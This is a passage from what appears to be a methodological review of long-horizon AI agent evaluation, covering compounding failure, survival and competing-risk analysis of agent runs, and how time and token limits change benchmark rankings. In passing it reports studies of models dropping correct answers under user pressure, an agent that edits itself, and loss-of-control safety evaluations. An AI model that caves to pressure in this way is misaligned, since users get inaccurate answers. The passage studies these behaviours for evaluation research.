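Khanal and colleagues control length less strictly. Each of their four length classes contains 33 tasks from each kind of work, but the long tasks aren't extended versions of the short ones. For example, one short software task is to fix a single indexing error, and one of the longest is to convert a program from Python 2 to Python 3.

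Their partial-credit score divides a task into three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1. In one database repair, finding the cause is worth 0.25, a working fix 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that completes only the first two subtasks gets 0.60, although it fails the task. This is the score that fell by about half from the shortest software tasks to the longest but hardly changed for document processing.

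Counting steps instead of human time helps explain the difference. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. One of the shortest document tasks takes 3 to 5 steps, so longer document tasks take people much more time but add few steps for agents.

The ten models also split into two groups on software tasks, and the overall fall describes neither group well. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, five models completed between 70% and 82%, and the other five completed between 0.5% and 21%.

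GLM-4.5 Air is Khanal and colleagues' main example of a model that looks best on short tasks but falls behind on longer ones. In one of their tables, it ranks first in the shortest class with 94.9% and fourth in the longest with 66.7%. In another, it ranks fourth in both, with 91% and 69%. Every figure in the first table is a multiple of 1/99, so that table probably counts one outcome for each of the 99 tasks, while the second averages all three runs. The second table is therefore more reliable. GLM-4.5 Air's rank doesn't fall there, but its score still drops 22 percentage points from the shortest class to the longest, compared with 11 to 13 for the three models above it. It is weakest at web research, where it completed 50% of the tasks in the two longer classes, compared with 77% in software and 91% in document processing.

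The effect of missing runs can also be mistaken for an effect of task length. In a 19-task trial, three models on free accounts used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones. Khanal and colleagues found that this inflated the models' average success by up to 15%, and they replaced these models before the main study.

### Does success fall faster than compounding predicts?

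Khanal and colleagues claim that success declines faster than geometrically, that is, faster than if every step carried the same independent risk of failure. To test this, they treat a medium task as two short ones and a long task as four. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so with constant risk it would complete 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, of long ones, but it completed only 22.2%.

The next table extends their rule to the longest class by counting each task in it as eight short ones. Each cell gives the predicted percentage, then the observed one.

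| Model | Short (observed) | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9 | 86.3 / 92.9 | 74.5 / 84.8 | 55.5 / 79.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8 | 57.5 / 47.5 | 33.0 / 22.2 | 10.9 / 34.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7 | 55.8 / 44.4 | 31.1 / 37.4 | 9.7 / 54.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5 | 28.6 / 12.1 | 8.2 / 12.1 | 0.7 / 8.1 |

Six of the ten models fall below the prediction on medium tasks, but only two do on long tasks and none do on the longest. Average success rises slightly, from 50.5% on long tasks to 52.1% on the longest, and six models improve. Success can never rise with length under compounding, so the longest tasks must be easier for their length than the others.

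The doubling rule also favors the claim. In human time, every task in the 30-to-120-minute class is at least six times as long as any short task. Compounding over six short tasks predicts 19% for Qwen3 30B, below the 22.2% it achieved.

Differences between tasks within a class also complicate the test. Suppose Qwen3 30B always solves half of the short tasks and solves the other half 51.6% of the time, which gives the same average of 75.8%. It would then solve four tasks of the same kind in a row 53.5% of the time on average, not 33.0%, so its shortfall on long tasks would be larger. But the long tasks are different tasks, and if their steps happen to be harder, they would produce the same shortfall without any effect of length. The study's data can't separate these possibilities, and for most models the claimed pattern disappears beyond 30 minutes.

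Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster decline to correlated errors, meaning that an agent that has made one mistake tends to make more. But for the same number of mistakes, correlation makes complete success more likely, because the mistakes fall in fewer runs. If each of two steps fails 10% of the time, both succeed in 81% of runs when failures are independent and in 90% when failures always coincide.

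They also cite early failures as evidence. GLM-4.5 Air stopped before completing the first subtask in 1% of runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest, and DeepSeek V3's share rose from 2% to 11%. These agents had not completed any subtask, so the figures could equally mean that long tasks are harder from the start. The first subtask of a long task may also be bigger, since tasks of every length have only three to six subtasks.

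### Notes and tool use on long tasks

In one comparison, Khanal and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the agent, giving each model a notepad whose contents the software showed it again at every turn. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, the notepad helped no model. It lowered the partial-credit score by 0.14 for Kimi K2.5 and 0.13 for Mistral 24B, while several other models' scores changed by 0.03 or less. Some of the harm may come from the evaluation's fixed budget of 120,000 input tokens per run, because the notes add text at every turn. The result is evidence against this simple notepad under this budget rather than against memory aids in general.

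Khanal and colleagues also try to detect "meltdowns", in which an agent stops working coherently. They measure the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls, which is higher when the calls are spread more evenly over more tools. This measure flagged 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, although these were two of the best models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies, which sometimes end in meltdowns.

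A simpler explanation is that the measure detects variety in tool use. Five calls exceed its threshold only if they use at least four different tools, as when an agent lists a folder, reads a file, edits it and runs the tests. An agent stuck repeating one call would have an entropy of zero. Khanal and colleagues have not yet checked the measure against a full set of hand-labelled runs, so its rates are weak evidence of how often agents break down.

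### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues proposed a more careful way to test for an effect beyond compounding in a position paper of July 2026. The evaluator divides a long task into stages and starts the agent at each stage from a checkpoint, a saved state in which all earlier stages are complete. If $q_i$ is the success rate at stage $i$ from its checkpoint, the expected success rate for the whole task is the product of all the $q_i$. The evaluator then runs the whole task without interruption and compares the two rates:

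$$\Gamma = \ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}$$

They call $\Gamma$ the horizon residual. It is zero if the stage results predict the full run exactly, positive if the agent does worse in the full run than they predict, and negative if it does better, for example because it can go back and repair an earlier stage.

Suppose a task has five stages and the agent passes each one 90% of the time when started from that stage's checkpoint. Compounding gives an expected success rate of 0.9⁵, or 59%, on the full task. If the agent completes the full task in 40% of runs, the residual is ln(0.59/0.40), or about 0.39, which measures the further fall from 59% to 40% that compounding doesn't account for.

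Each stage $i$ contributes $\ln(q_i/r_i)$ to the residual, where $r_i$ is the success rate at that stage among full runs that reach it. The following invented rates produce the same total.

| Stage | From checkpoint | In the full run | Contribution | Full runs left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 90% | 88% | 0.02 | 79 |
| 3 | 90% | 80% | 0.12 | 63 |
| 4 | 90% | 75% | 0.18 | 48 |
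| 5 | 90% | 84% | 0.07 | 40 |

Stage 4 contributes most, but the cause may lie earlier. A badly designed database table from stage 2 might pass its own tests and cause trouble only when the agent builds on it. The later rates also come from fewer runs, which may be on easier tasks.

Estimating a residual precisely takes many runs. With 100 runs from each checkpoint and 100 full runs, the 95% interval around 0.39 is roughly 0.11 to 0.67. With 30 of each, it is about −0.12 to 0.90, which includes zero. Both intervals treat runs as independent, but runs of the same task tend to have similar outcomes, so Peng and colleagues recommend resampling whole tasks instead.

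As with pass^k, evaluators should multiply the stage success rates within each task before averaging over tasks. If the agent passes every stage of half the tasks and 80% of the stages of the other half, its average stage rate is still 90%, but its expected success rate is 66%. For an observed success rate of 40%, the residual rises from 0.39 to 0.51.

### Comparison runs needed before blaming length

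A positive residual shows that full runs and separate stages give different results, but does not explain why. The stages may not be equivalent in the two settings. A checkpoint can reveal how to divide the task or which files matter, so the agent in the full run should receive the same information. Five separate runs may also allow more tokens and retries in total than one long run. Peng and colleagues recommend making the comparison twice, once with equal budgets per stage and once with equal total budgets.

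If the gap remains, an evaluator could next run stage 5 in four ways to find out whether it comes from the conversation or from the files the agent has changed.

| Files at the start of stage 5 | Conversation the agent sees | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct checkpoint | New | Ability at stage 5 alone |
| Correct checkpoint | From the full run | Effect of the earlier text |
| Agent's own work | New | Effect of the earlier changes |
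| Agent's own work | From the full run | Both together |

If success drops only in the second and fourth rows, shortening or resetting the conversation should help. If it drops in the third and fourth, the agent needs stronger checks on its earlier work. Sinha and colleagues' prepared histories are a version of the second row, and ChainSWE's comparison of correct and inherited code is closer to the third. To separate the effect of the conversation's content from the effect of its length, the evaluator would also need an error-free conversation of the same length.

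Another useful control keeps the amount of work fixed and varies how much the stages depend on one another. An agent could make five unrelated repairs in one run and, in another, five repairs of similar difficulty that each build on the last. If it does equally well on both, dependence isn't the problem. If it does badly only on the linked repairs, the number of steps alone doesn't explain the failure.

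Results from SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 software milestones that Peng and colleagues discuss, show why the comparison with compounding has to come first. Agents score about 80% or more when they start each milestone from correct code, but the best score in continuous work on one codebase is 38%. Compounding alone could produce much of this gap, without any further effect of length. If a milestone depends on three earlier ones and an agent completes each of the four 80% of the time, it completes all four only 41% of the time. Working out how much of the gap compounding leaves unexplained would require knowing the actual dependencies between milestones.

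## Experiments that record when an agent fails

Checkpoints narrow a failure down to one stage of a task. An experiment can also record the step at which each run fails, so that the horizon is the observed number of steps into the run. This can reveal large differences between two agents with the same pass rate, since a failure at step 95 wastes 19 times as many steps as one at step 5.

Experiments that record when an agent fails track the same runs from one step to the next, so analyzing them doesn't require the prefix assumption that METR's success curves need. But as with those curves, a mix of easy and hard runs can make the hazard appear to fall even if it doesn't fall within any single run.

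### A survival curve for ten runs

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks with a limit of ten steps. Four runs fail, at steps 1, 1, 5 and 8. Four succeed, at steps 3, 3, 4 and 9. A server crash ends one at step 5, and the last is still going at the limit. For now, every run that ends without failing counts as censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival is

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_j}{n_j}\right)$$

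where $n_j$ is the number of runs still under observation at step $j$ (the runs at risk) and $d_j$ is the number that fail there.

| Step | Runs at risk | Failures | Other endings | Hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | – | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 2 successes | 0% | 80% |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 success | 0% | 80% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 crash | 20% | 64% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | – | 33% | 43% |
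| 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 success | 0% | 43% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 at the limit | 0% | 43% |

The crashed run counts among the five at risk at step 5. Removing it before counting failures would raise the hazard to 25%. *ATLAS* (2026), a method for predicting patients' survival, likewise counts deaths at each step before removing anyone censored at that step. The end of the curve is the least certain because few runs get that far. Greenwood's formula, the usual one for this purpose, gives the final estimate of 43% a standard error of about 21 percentage points.

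The restricted mean survival time reduces the curve to one number, the average number of steps survived up to a fixed point $\tau$. It is the area under the curve:

$$\text{RMST}(\tau) = \sum_{m=0}^{\tau-1} \hat{S}(m)$$

For the ten runs and $\tau = 10$, the restricted mean survival time is 1 + 4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.427, or about 7.0 steps. Unlike the median, it exists even if most runs never fail. But it depends on $\tau$, and if two agents' survival curves cross, a larger $\tau$ can reverse their ranking.

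### Runs that succeed can no longer fail

The assumption that censored runs would have failed at the same rate as the others is reasonable for the crashed run but not for the four successful runs. Success is a competing event, which means that a run that has succeeded can no longer fail.

Read as a forecast, the curve implies that 57% of runs fail within ten steps. The same calculation for success, with failures counted as censored, gives 69%. These add up to 126%, so they can't both be the actual shares of runs that fail and succeed within ten steps.

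The remedy is the cumulative incidence, which *The Loss or the Architecture?* (2026), a comparison of survival models, defines as the probability that an event of a given type happens by time $t$ and is the first to happen. The standard estimate, named after Aalen and Johansen, is

$$\hat{F}_k(t) = \sum_{j \le t} U_{j-1}\,\frac{d_{k,j}}{n_j}$$

Here $d_{k,j}$ is the number of runs that end in event $k$ at step $j$, and $U_{j-1}$ is the estimated share of runs that have neither failed nor succeeded before step $j$.

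| Step | Still going before the step | Fraction ending there | Failed so far | Succeeded so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2/10 fail | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 2/8 succeed | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 60% | 1/6 succeed | 20% | 30% |
| 5 | 50% | 1/5 fail | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 40% | 1/3 fail | 43% | 30% |
| 9 | 27% | 1/2 succeed | 43% | 43% |

The remaining 13% are unfinished at the limit, so the three shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding. The estimated failure rate is 43% instead of 57%. It is slightly above the raw rate of four in ten because the method divides the crashed run's share among the three runs that lasted longer.

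How quickly an agent succeeds also affects how often it fails. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, works out the case in which every hazard is constant. If an agent has a chance $f$ of failing and a chance $s$ of succeeding at each step, and nothing else stops it, it eventually fails in a share $f/(f+s)$ of runs. An agent with a 2% chance of failing and an 8% chance of succeeding at each step therefore fails in 20% of runs. A slower agent with the same 2% risk but only a 2% chance of succeeding fails in 50%. A Kaplan–Meier curve that censors successes would look the same for both agents. It correctly describes their risk per step but not the share of their runs that will fail.

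In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) treat right and wrong answers to mathematics questions as competing events and measure time in tokens. Ten model set-ups attempted 2,787 questions ten times each. On one number-theory question, Qwen3-8B gave the right answer after 1,478 tokens in one attempt. In another, it made a division error and gave a wrong answer after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it was still calculating when it reached the 4,096-token limit.

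The weaker models, from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, failed mostly by giving wrong answers. Three stronger models more often ran out of tokens, although the most accurate model, Gemma4-31B, rarely did. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish these two kinds of failure, but they need different remedies, since a larger token limit can help only a model that runs out. In every set-up, the hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell. Harder questions probably take longer, so the fall doesn't show that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

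### Comparing hazards between conditions

Discrete-time hazard regression estimates how a condition, such as a different prompt, changes the risk of failure:

$$\ln\frac{h_i(t)}{1-h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x_i$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the hazard of run $i$ at step $t$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the run has the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The term $\alpha_t$ lets the underlying risk take any value at each step. The analyst enters one row for each step of a run, so a run that fails at step 5 supplies four rows marked 0 and one marked 1, while a censored run supplies only zeros. Without the condition term, the regression reproduces the hazards in the Kaplan–Meier table.

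$e^{\beta}$ is an odds ratio, and this simple form assumes it is the same at every step. If it is 2, the condition doubles the odds of failing at each step. If the condition instead raises the odds early and lowers them late, the fitted model still gives a single odds ratio, perhaps close to 1. To detect the change, the analyst has to let $\beta$ vary with $t$ or compare the survival curves directly.

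### One marshmallow now or two later

Bogdanov and colleagues used these methods in an experiment modelled on the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, which stand for minutes, an agent replies that it is either waiting or eating the marshmallow. Eating earns one point and ends the run, and waiting to the end earns two.

The 64 conditions combine four factors. The agent may or may not see what other agents do. The prompt may give it an age (child, adult or senior) and an attitude to sweets (craving, liking or neutral), and either requires or allows it to ask itself questions before deciding. Eight models completed 84,540 runs. No event other than eating can end the wait early, and every run has the same end point, so the Kaplan–Meier curve is the share of agents still waiting.

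Bogdanov and colleagues report that 17.6% of agents ate the marshmallow at some step and that 6.2% did so at the start. They don't formally define the second figure, but they describe it as the share that eats at minute 1. About 35% of failures therefore happened at the start, compared with less than 6% if agents that had not yet eaten were equally likely to eat at every step. Agents that got past the start had an average chance of only about 0.7% of eating at each later step.

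The overall rate of 17.6% doesn't match the counts, since 14,025 claims in 84,540 runs is 16.6%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It does give average completion rates across conditions for agents that see others and agents that don't, and the mean of the two is exactly the overall completion rate of 82.45%. The 17.6% is therefore probably an average that gives every combination of model and condition equal weight, however many runs it has. If the 6.2% is the same kind of average, the 35% still holds.

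Two other summary figures need care. The paper reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps, but over 20 steps the agents that waited to the end would alone contribute 16.49. That mean fits a window of 19 steps in which failing agents lasted about 4.6 steps on average. The paper also gives a median of about 17 steps for agents that failed, which is impossible with an average that low.

The models differed in when they failed. The table counts the failures for which Bogdanov and colleagues classified a reason. The counts aren't failure rates, because models may have had different numbers of runs.

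| Pattern | Models | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk throughout | GPT-4o-mini; Claude 3 Haiku | 15; 267 |
| Early peak | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite; GPT-OSS-20B | 4,545; 1,363 |
| Early peak and a rise in steps 14–19 | Llama 3.1 8B; Devstral Small | 2,123; 1,183 |
| Classified inconsistently | Qwen3-235B; DeepSeek 3.1 | 934; 3,350 |

The paper puts Qwen3 in the low-risk group in one place and the early-peak group in another. It also puts DeepSeek in the early-peak group in one place and a separate "context-sensitive" group in another. GPT-4o-mini rarely fails, and its failure pattern is also uncertain because it is based on only 15 failures.

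The prompts explain much of the early peak. At each step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for agents told to be a child as for those told to be an adult, and 5.60 times as high for those told to be a senior. If an adult's hazard were 0.5% per step, a child's would be about 4.2%, and over 20 steps 10% of adults and 57% of children would eat. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the instructions about age and sweets, nearly all agents waited to the end. The pooled hazard may therefore fall after the first step mainly because the most susceptible agents have already eaten, not because waiting makes an agent less likely to eat.

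### Reasons that change with time

The agents write out their reasoning before each decision. Bogdanov and colleagues had a language model sort the last reasoning before each claim into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with their own on a sample of 200. Among agents that failed in steps 0 to 5, 42.6% cited impulse or craving. Among those that failed in steps 14 to 19, only 16.0% did, while 42.4% weighed costs and benefits and 19.7% cited fatigue.

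Each failed run gives only one reason, so these data never show an agent changing its reasons. Early and late failures may instead come from different mixes of agents. Impulse accounted for 53.8% of failures among agents playing children, while cost-benefit reasoning accounted for 63.8% among those playing seniors. If the agents playing children fail earlier, impulse will be a more common reason in early failures even if no agent's reasoning changes. Comparing early and late failures of the same model with the same prompt would test this. Talk of fatigue also doesn't mean that a model tires. Bogdanov and colleagues think that the models probably repeat how people describe waiting, or that fatigue is a more plausible excuse after many minutes.

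Failing agents whose texts contained more words such as "because" and "however" also contradicted themselves more often, but the correlation was only 0.04, too weak to be useful for monitoring.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports 19,200 runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone. These are probably the same Gemini runs as in the other paper, since both papers report 15 invalid runs and nearly the same number of Gemini failures. Of these agents, 12.5% ate at the start and 24.1% ate overall, so about half of the failures happened at the start.

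At each step, the odds of eating were 0.78 times as high for Gemini agents that couldn't see others as for those that could. Across all eight models the ratio was 0.99, so there was no detectable effect. Pooling models can therefore hide an effect on one of them, just as pooling task lengths can. Even for Gemini the practical difference was small, since 76.3% of agents that couldn't see others waited to the end, compared with 75.4% of those that could.

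### Conversations that press a model to change its answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, applied survival analysis to conversations with nine models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. They kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. Each conversation then had up to eight follow-up messages pressing the model to change that answer. They counted the first inconsistent answer as the event and censored conversations without one by round 8. The data cover 36,951 turns.

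An abrupt change of content between consecutive user messages sharply raised the hazard. This effect varied in size over the conversation, which violates the assumption that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount throughout. Li and colleagues got better predictions from models in which a factor stretches or shortens the time to failure.

The paper also concludes that change accumulated over the whole conversation protects a model, but the evidence is weak. The total can only grow while a conversation survives, so long conversations tend to have high totals whether or not change protects the model. Conversations that have survived several abrupt changes are also a selected group. Elsewhere, the paper classes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as high-risk, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds.

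The same problem may have made the predictions look too good. One of the time-stretching models had a prediction error of zero, to three decimal places, at round 8. This suggests that its inputs, which summarise whole conversations, revealed how long each one lasted. A warning system that Li and colleagues built on a model of this type flagged 76% of failing conversations before they failed and 19% of those that lasted. They tested it only on past conversations. The system would also need a test that uses only the turns so far.

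### From artificial tasks to working agents

The failure rates in the marshmallow experiment are weak evidence of how often working agents fail. An agent told to play a child who craves sweets is arguably following its instructions when it eats at once. The 20 steps are also nearly identical, unlike those of the reimbursement claim in OSWorld 2.0. Most of the models were small or already old in 2026, and newer ones may fail differently. For example, Sinha and colleagues found that a history of errors made older models perform worse but did not affect models trained to reason before answering.

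Another obstacle is that working agents can recover from mistakes. Eating the marshmallow ends the run, and Li and colleagues count the first inconsistent answer as final, but a coding agent may break a program at step 12 and repair it at step 15. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, cites earlier work that found many successful runs relied on fragile trial and error. Counting the first mistake as the failure would misclassify such runs. An analyst could instead use the first mistake that the agent never corrects, but can identify it only afterwards. If the agent makes that mistake at step 12 and gives up at step 80, the failure can count as early or late depending on which step the analyst records.

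The methods carry over better than the numbers do, if evaluators keep the necessary records. Bouke examined 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of these, 79 didn't distinguish running out of budget from failing, and only 26 released step-by-step records, six of them only in part. Without those records, outside researchers can't calculate the hazard at any step. The counts are approximate, because a second reader agreed with Bouke's answers on these two points in only about three-quarters of a sample.

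## How a fixed time or step limit changes the result

An agent's score also depends on how long the evaluator lets each run continue. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, plots success against the number of steps allowed. For $n$ runs and an evaluation limit of $b$ steps, the success rate is

$$S(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\,\mathbf{1}[C_i \le b]$$

Here $u_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C_i$ is the number of steps it uses, and the last term is 1 only if the run stays within the limit. A published score is one point on this curve, and two agents' curves can cross. Suppose a fast agent succeeds in four of ten runs, always within 12 steps. A slow agent succeeds in six of ten, one of them within 15 steps and the other five in 16 to 30 steps. The fast agent leads 40% to 10% with a 15-step limit but trails 40% to 60% with a 30-step limit.

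Some curves never cross, so the same agent leads at every limit. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) compares an agent in a simulated environment before and after it edited itself. The edited version led by 40.0% to 36.5% within 40 steps and by 45.2% to 41.6% within 50, so raising the limit raised both scores but hardly changed the difference. By contrast, *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (Guedes de Souza and Panisson, 2026) gave four models between 64 and 4,096 tokens to answer reasoning questions, and the models' ranking reversed on all three benchmarks. On 3 to 19% of the questions, accuracy fell at some point as the limit rose. The formula can't show such a fall because it applies different limits to the same recorded runs, and finding one requires new runs at each limit.

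### People and agents on RE-Bench

RE-Bench, which Wijk and colleagues at METR published in 2024, is the best-known case of AI agents outscoring human experts under a short time limit but falling behind under a longer one. It consists of the seven machine-learning research problems that METR later included in its original time-horizon suite. Each problem has a continuous score, rescaled so that the starting solution gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. With 2 hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. The experts were narrowly ahead at 8 hours and scored about twice as high as the best agents at 32 hours.

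Kwa and colleagues explain that the experts had a fixed limit of eight hours and instructions to get the highest score they could. The 32-hour result is the best of four such attempts, so no expert worked on a problem for 32 hours. Wijk and colleagues also divided the agents' time into separate attempts and kept the best one. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) report that some agents did best with many 30-minute attempts and others with fewer two-hour attempts.

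Keeping the best attempt raises the score even if nobody works longer. If experts' eight-hour scores were normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the best of four would average about 1.1. The human lead at 32 hours comes partly from this variation between attempts. A research team could also keep its best attempt, since RE-Bench lets participants check their score on most problems. But the result doesn't show what one person or one agent would achieve in 32 hours of continuous work.

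The two-hour comparison may be unfair to the human experts, because their scores come from partway through attempts planned for eight hours, and they might have worked differently with only two. But the experts could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores.

Dividing the time also explains why agents can look much weaker at eight hours in other accounts of the same benchmark. The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview with a METR researcher, puts leading models between the 10th and 40th percentile of experts over eight hours, and says taking the best of several runs improved their ranking significantly. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) places that model at the 24th percentile with eight hours per problem.

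### PaperBench's 36-hour run

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can write code from scratch that reproduces the results of a machine-learning paper. A language model grades the code against a detailed checklist. Starace and colleagues ran OpenAI's o1 continuously for 36 hours on four papers and graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours. People who held or were studying for a PhD in machine learning attempted the same papers.

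The o1 agent was ahead at first but improved little after the first hour, and people overtook it after about 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they scored 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. This comparison favours people because three people attempted each paper and only the one with the best work after a week continued, whereas o1's curve averages its repeated runs. o1's plateau doesn't depend on this selection. Across all 20 papers, it averaged 24.4% when given 12 hours and 26.0% when given 36.

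Because of this plateau, *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) limited its own runs on part of the benchmark to one hour. The limit saves money but reflects a weakness of one generation of agents, so a later agent that made most of its progress in the fifth hour would get no credit for that progress.

### Agents of 2026 with up to a day to work

Newer agents do keep improving during long runs. In *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), six models each worked on 25 tasks on making AI software more efficient, with 12 hours for the smaller tasks and 24 for the rest. In 135 of the 150 runs, the best score rose during the second half of the time. Many of these gains were small, with a median of about 3% among runs that already had a positive score, but 33 runs gained more than 10%. In 51 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its total time without one,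 so a flat stretch doesn't prove that an agent has reached its limit.

The clearest evidence of crossing curves comes from OWE-Bench, a set of 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft and speeding up a database, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Cole and colleagues ran six models at the full time limits and at fractions down to 1/128, or less than four minutes for a typical eight-hour task. They scored each result on a scale where the starting solution gets 0% and an estimate of the best attainable result gets 100%.

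OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one-eighth of the full time. The two models were level at one-quarter, and Fable led 54.6% to 44.2% at the full limit. Each doubling of the time limit added about 5 points for the two GPT models, while the gain per doubling for the two Claude models rose from about 2 points at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest.

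This reversal is unlikely to be noise. At the full limit, the 95% interval for Fable's lead runs from 3.7 to 17.1 points. With one-sixteenth of the time or less, Fable beat Astra on at most 4 of the 26 tasks. The size of Fable's final lead is less certain. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks that were too easy for any of four models, including Astra but not Fable 5.2, and acknowledge that such filtering can disadvantage the models used for it.

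Infrathon shows a similar reversal, but the evidence is weaker. Astra led Claude Opus 5.5 after a quarter of the time, and Opus led from the halfway point on. Hu and colleagues rank the models on each task, and Astra's early lead was only six places in total across 25 tasks, with one run per model on each task. The two models also used different agent software.

Cole and colleagues used the same two benchmarks to test whether several short runs can replace a long one, as RE-Bench's method of adding up hours might suggest. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol either the full time or two attempts with half the time each, and submitted whichever attempt did better on the test cases that the agent could see. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher. It still led by 3.4 points when the better half-length attempt was chosen using the final scores.

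Hu and colleagues compared the best of four quarter-length runs with one long run. The best short run reached 103% of the long run's performance on the smallest tasks but only 77% on tasks that involve a whole training or serving system. A curve built from the best of many short attempts can therefore understate what an agent achieves in one long attempt on such tasks.

The two benchmarks show that leading agents no longer plateau at one hour the way o1 did. Neither benchmark tested people on the same tasks with the same time limits, so they don't show whether people would still overtake these agents after a day or two.

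### The limit an agent is told

An evaluator can plot success rate against the limit without new runs by checking which finished runs would have succeeded under each lower limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) does this for token limits, counting a task as solved only if the original run solved it within the simulated limit. The method assumes that the agent would have done the same things under the lower limit.

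That assumption is wrong for Claude Opus 5.5. Cole and colleagues told the model it had either four or eight hours and changed nothing else. When told it had eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher on aircraft design and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges. Yet 38 of its 48 eight-hour aircraft runs finished within four hours, and no run reached its limit. When told it had four hours, it often stopped after about one hour. Rescoring the eight-hour runs with a four-hour limit would leave those 38 results unchanged and miss most of this effect.

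Models respond differently to a limit. Both GPT models worked almost to the end of every limit, while Fable 5.2 stopped after 82 to 88% of the time it had. GLM-5.3 worked for the same length of time and got the same score on the aircraft whether Cole and colleagues told it that it had eight hours or sixteen. A stated limit can therefore change the gap between two models even if it doesn't cut off any runs.

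*AlphaDiana* (2026) rescored recorded runs of four agent systems at 17 lower time limits, and in eight sets of results the ranking stayed the same. This seems to conflict with evidence that limits change rankings, but it covers only limits at which all four systems kept more than 99% of their accuracy, so the ranking had little room to change.

The unit of the limit also matters. Fable leads Astra on OWE-Bench when one compares them by time. At equal token counts, Astra leads across the full range its runs reach, and Fable overtakes it only by using more tokens, with 211 million per full-length attempt against Astra's 89 million. Fable's attempts are still cheaper, at about $105 against $235. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) gave five models budgets of between $1 and $50 per task. A larger budget most helped models with expensive tokens, such as Claude Fable 5, because a small budget bought them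 very few tokens.

A time limit may be a poor measure of how much an agent can think. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), running code and other tools took 54 to 73% of the time, depending on the model, so the time limit mostly restricted how much code the agent could run.

### Runs that stop at the limit

An evaluator still has to decide how to score the runs that reach the limit. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) considers agents that estimate, after every step, their chance of eventually succeeding. To grade these estimates, the evaluator needs to know how each run would have ended, but a limit can stop the run before the outcome is known. The paper sets out when the fact that a run was stopped gives no information about how it would have ended.

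Raghu and colleagues make two assumptions. First, for any given task, the stopping point must not depend on when the outcome would have become clear. Second, once the evaluator has seen everything up to that point, the fact that the run stopped there must add no information about whether it would have succeeded. A step limit chosen in advance normally satisfies both assumptions, but a monitor that ends runs because they look likely to fail does not. The first assumption also fails if evaluators vary the limit and the agent adjusts its pace to match, as Opus 5.5 does.

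Stops that the agent causes should be treated differently. If the agent's output is so malformed that the software can't read the next command, or if the agent announces that the task is impossible, the stop is evidence about its ability. Treating such a run as censored would credit the agent with success it had shown no sign of reaching. Cole and colleagues rightly give invalid submissions the lowest score.

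A limit stops the slow runs, which may be slow because the agent is stuck. The stopped runs are therefore not a random sample, even when the limit is set in advance. In the next example, two agents each make 100 runs with a limit of 30 steps. The slow agent succeeds in 40, fails in 20 and reaches the limit in 40. The fast agent succeeds in 45, fails in 45 and reaches the limit in 10.

| Treatment of runs that reach the limit | Slow agent | Fast agent |
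|---|---|---|
| Count them as failed | 40% | 45% |
| Drop them | 67% | 50% |
| Treat them as censored, if a quarter would have succeeded | 50% | 48% |

If runs that reach a 30-step limit without finishing are counted as failures, the success rate measures exactly how often the agent finishes the job within 30 steps. It underestimates what the agent could do with more time.

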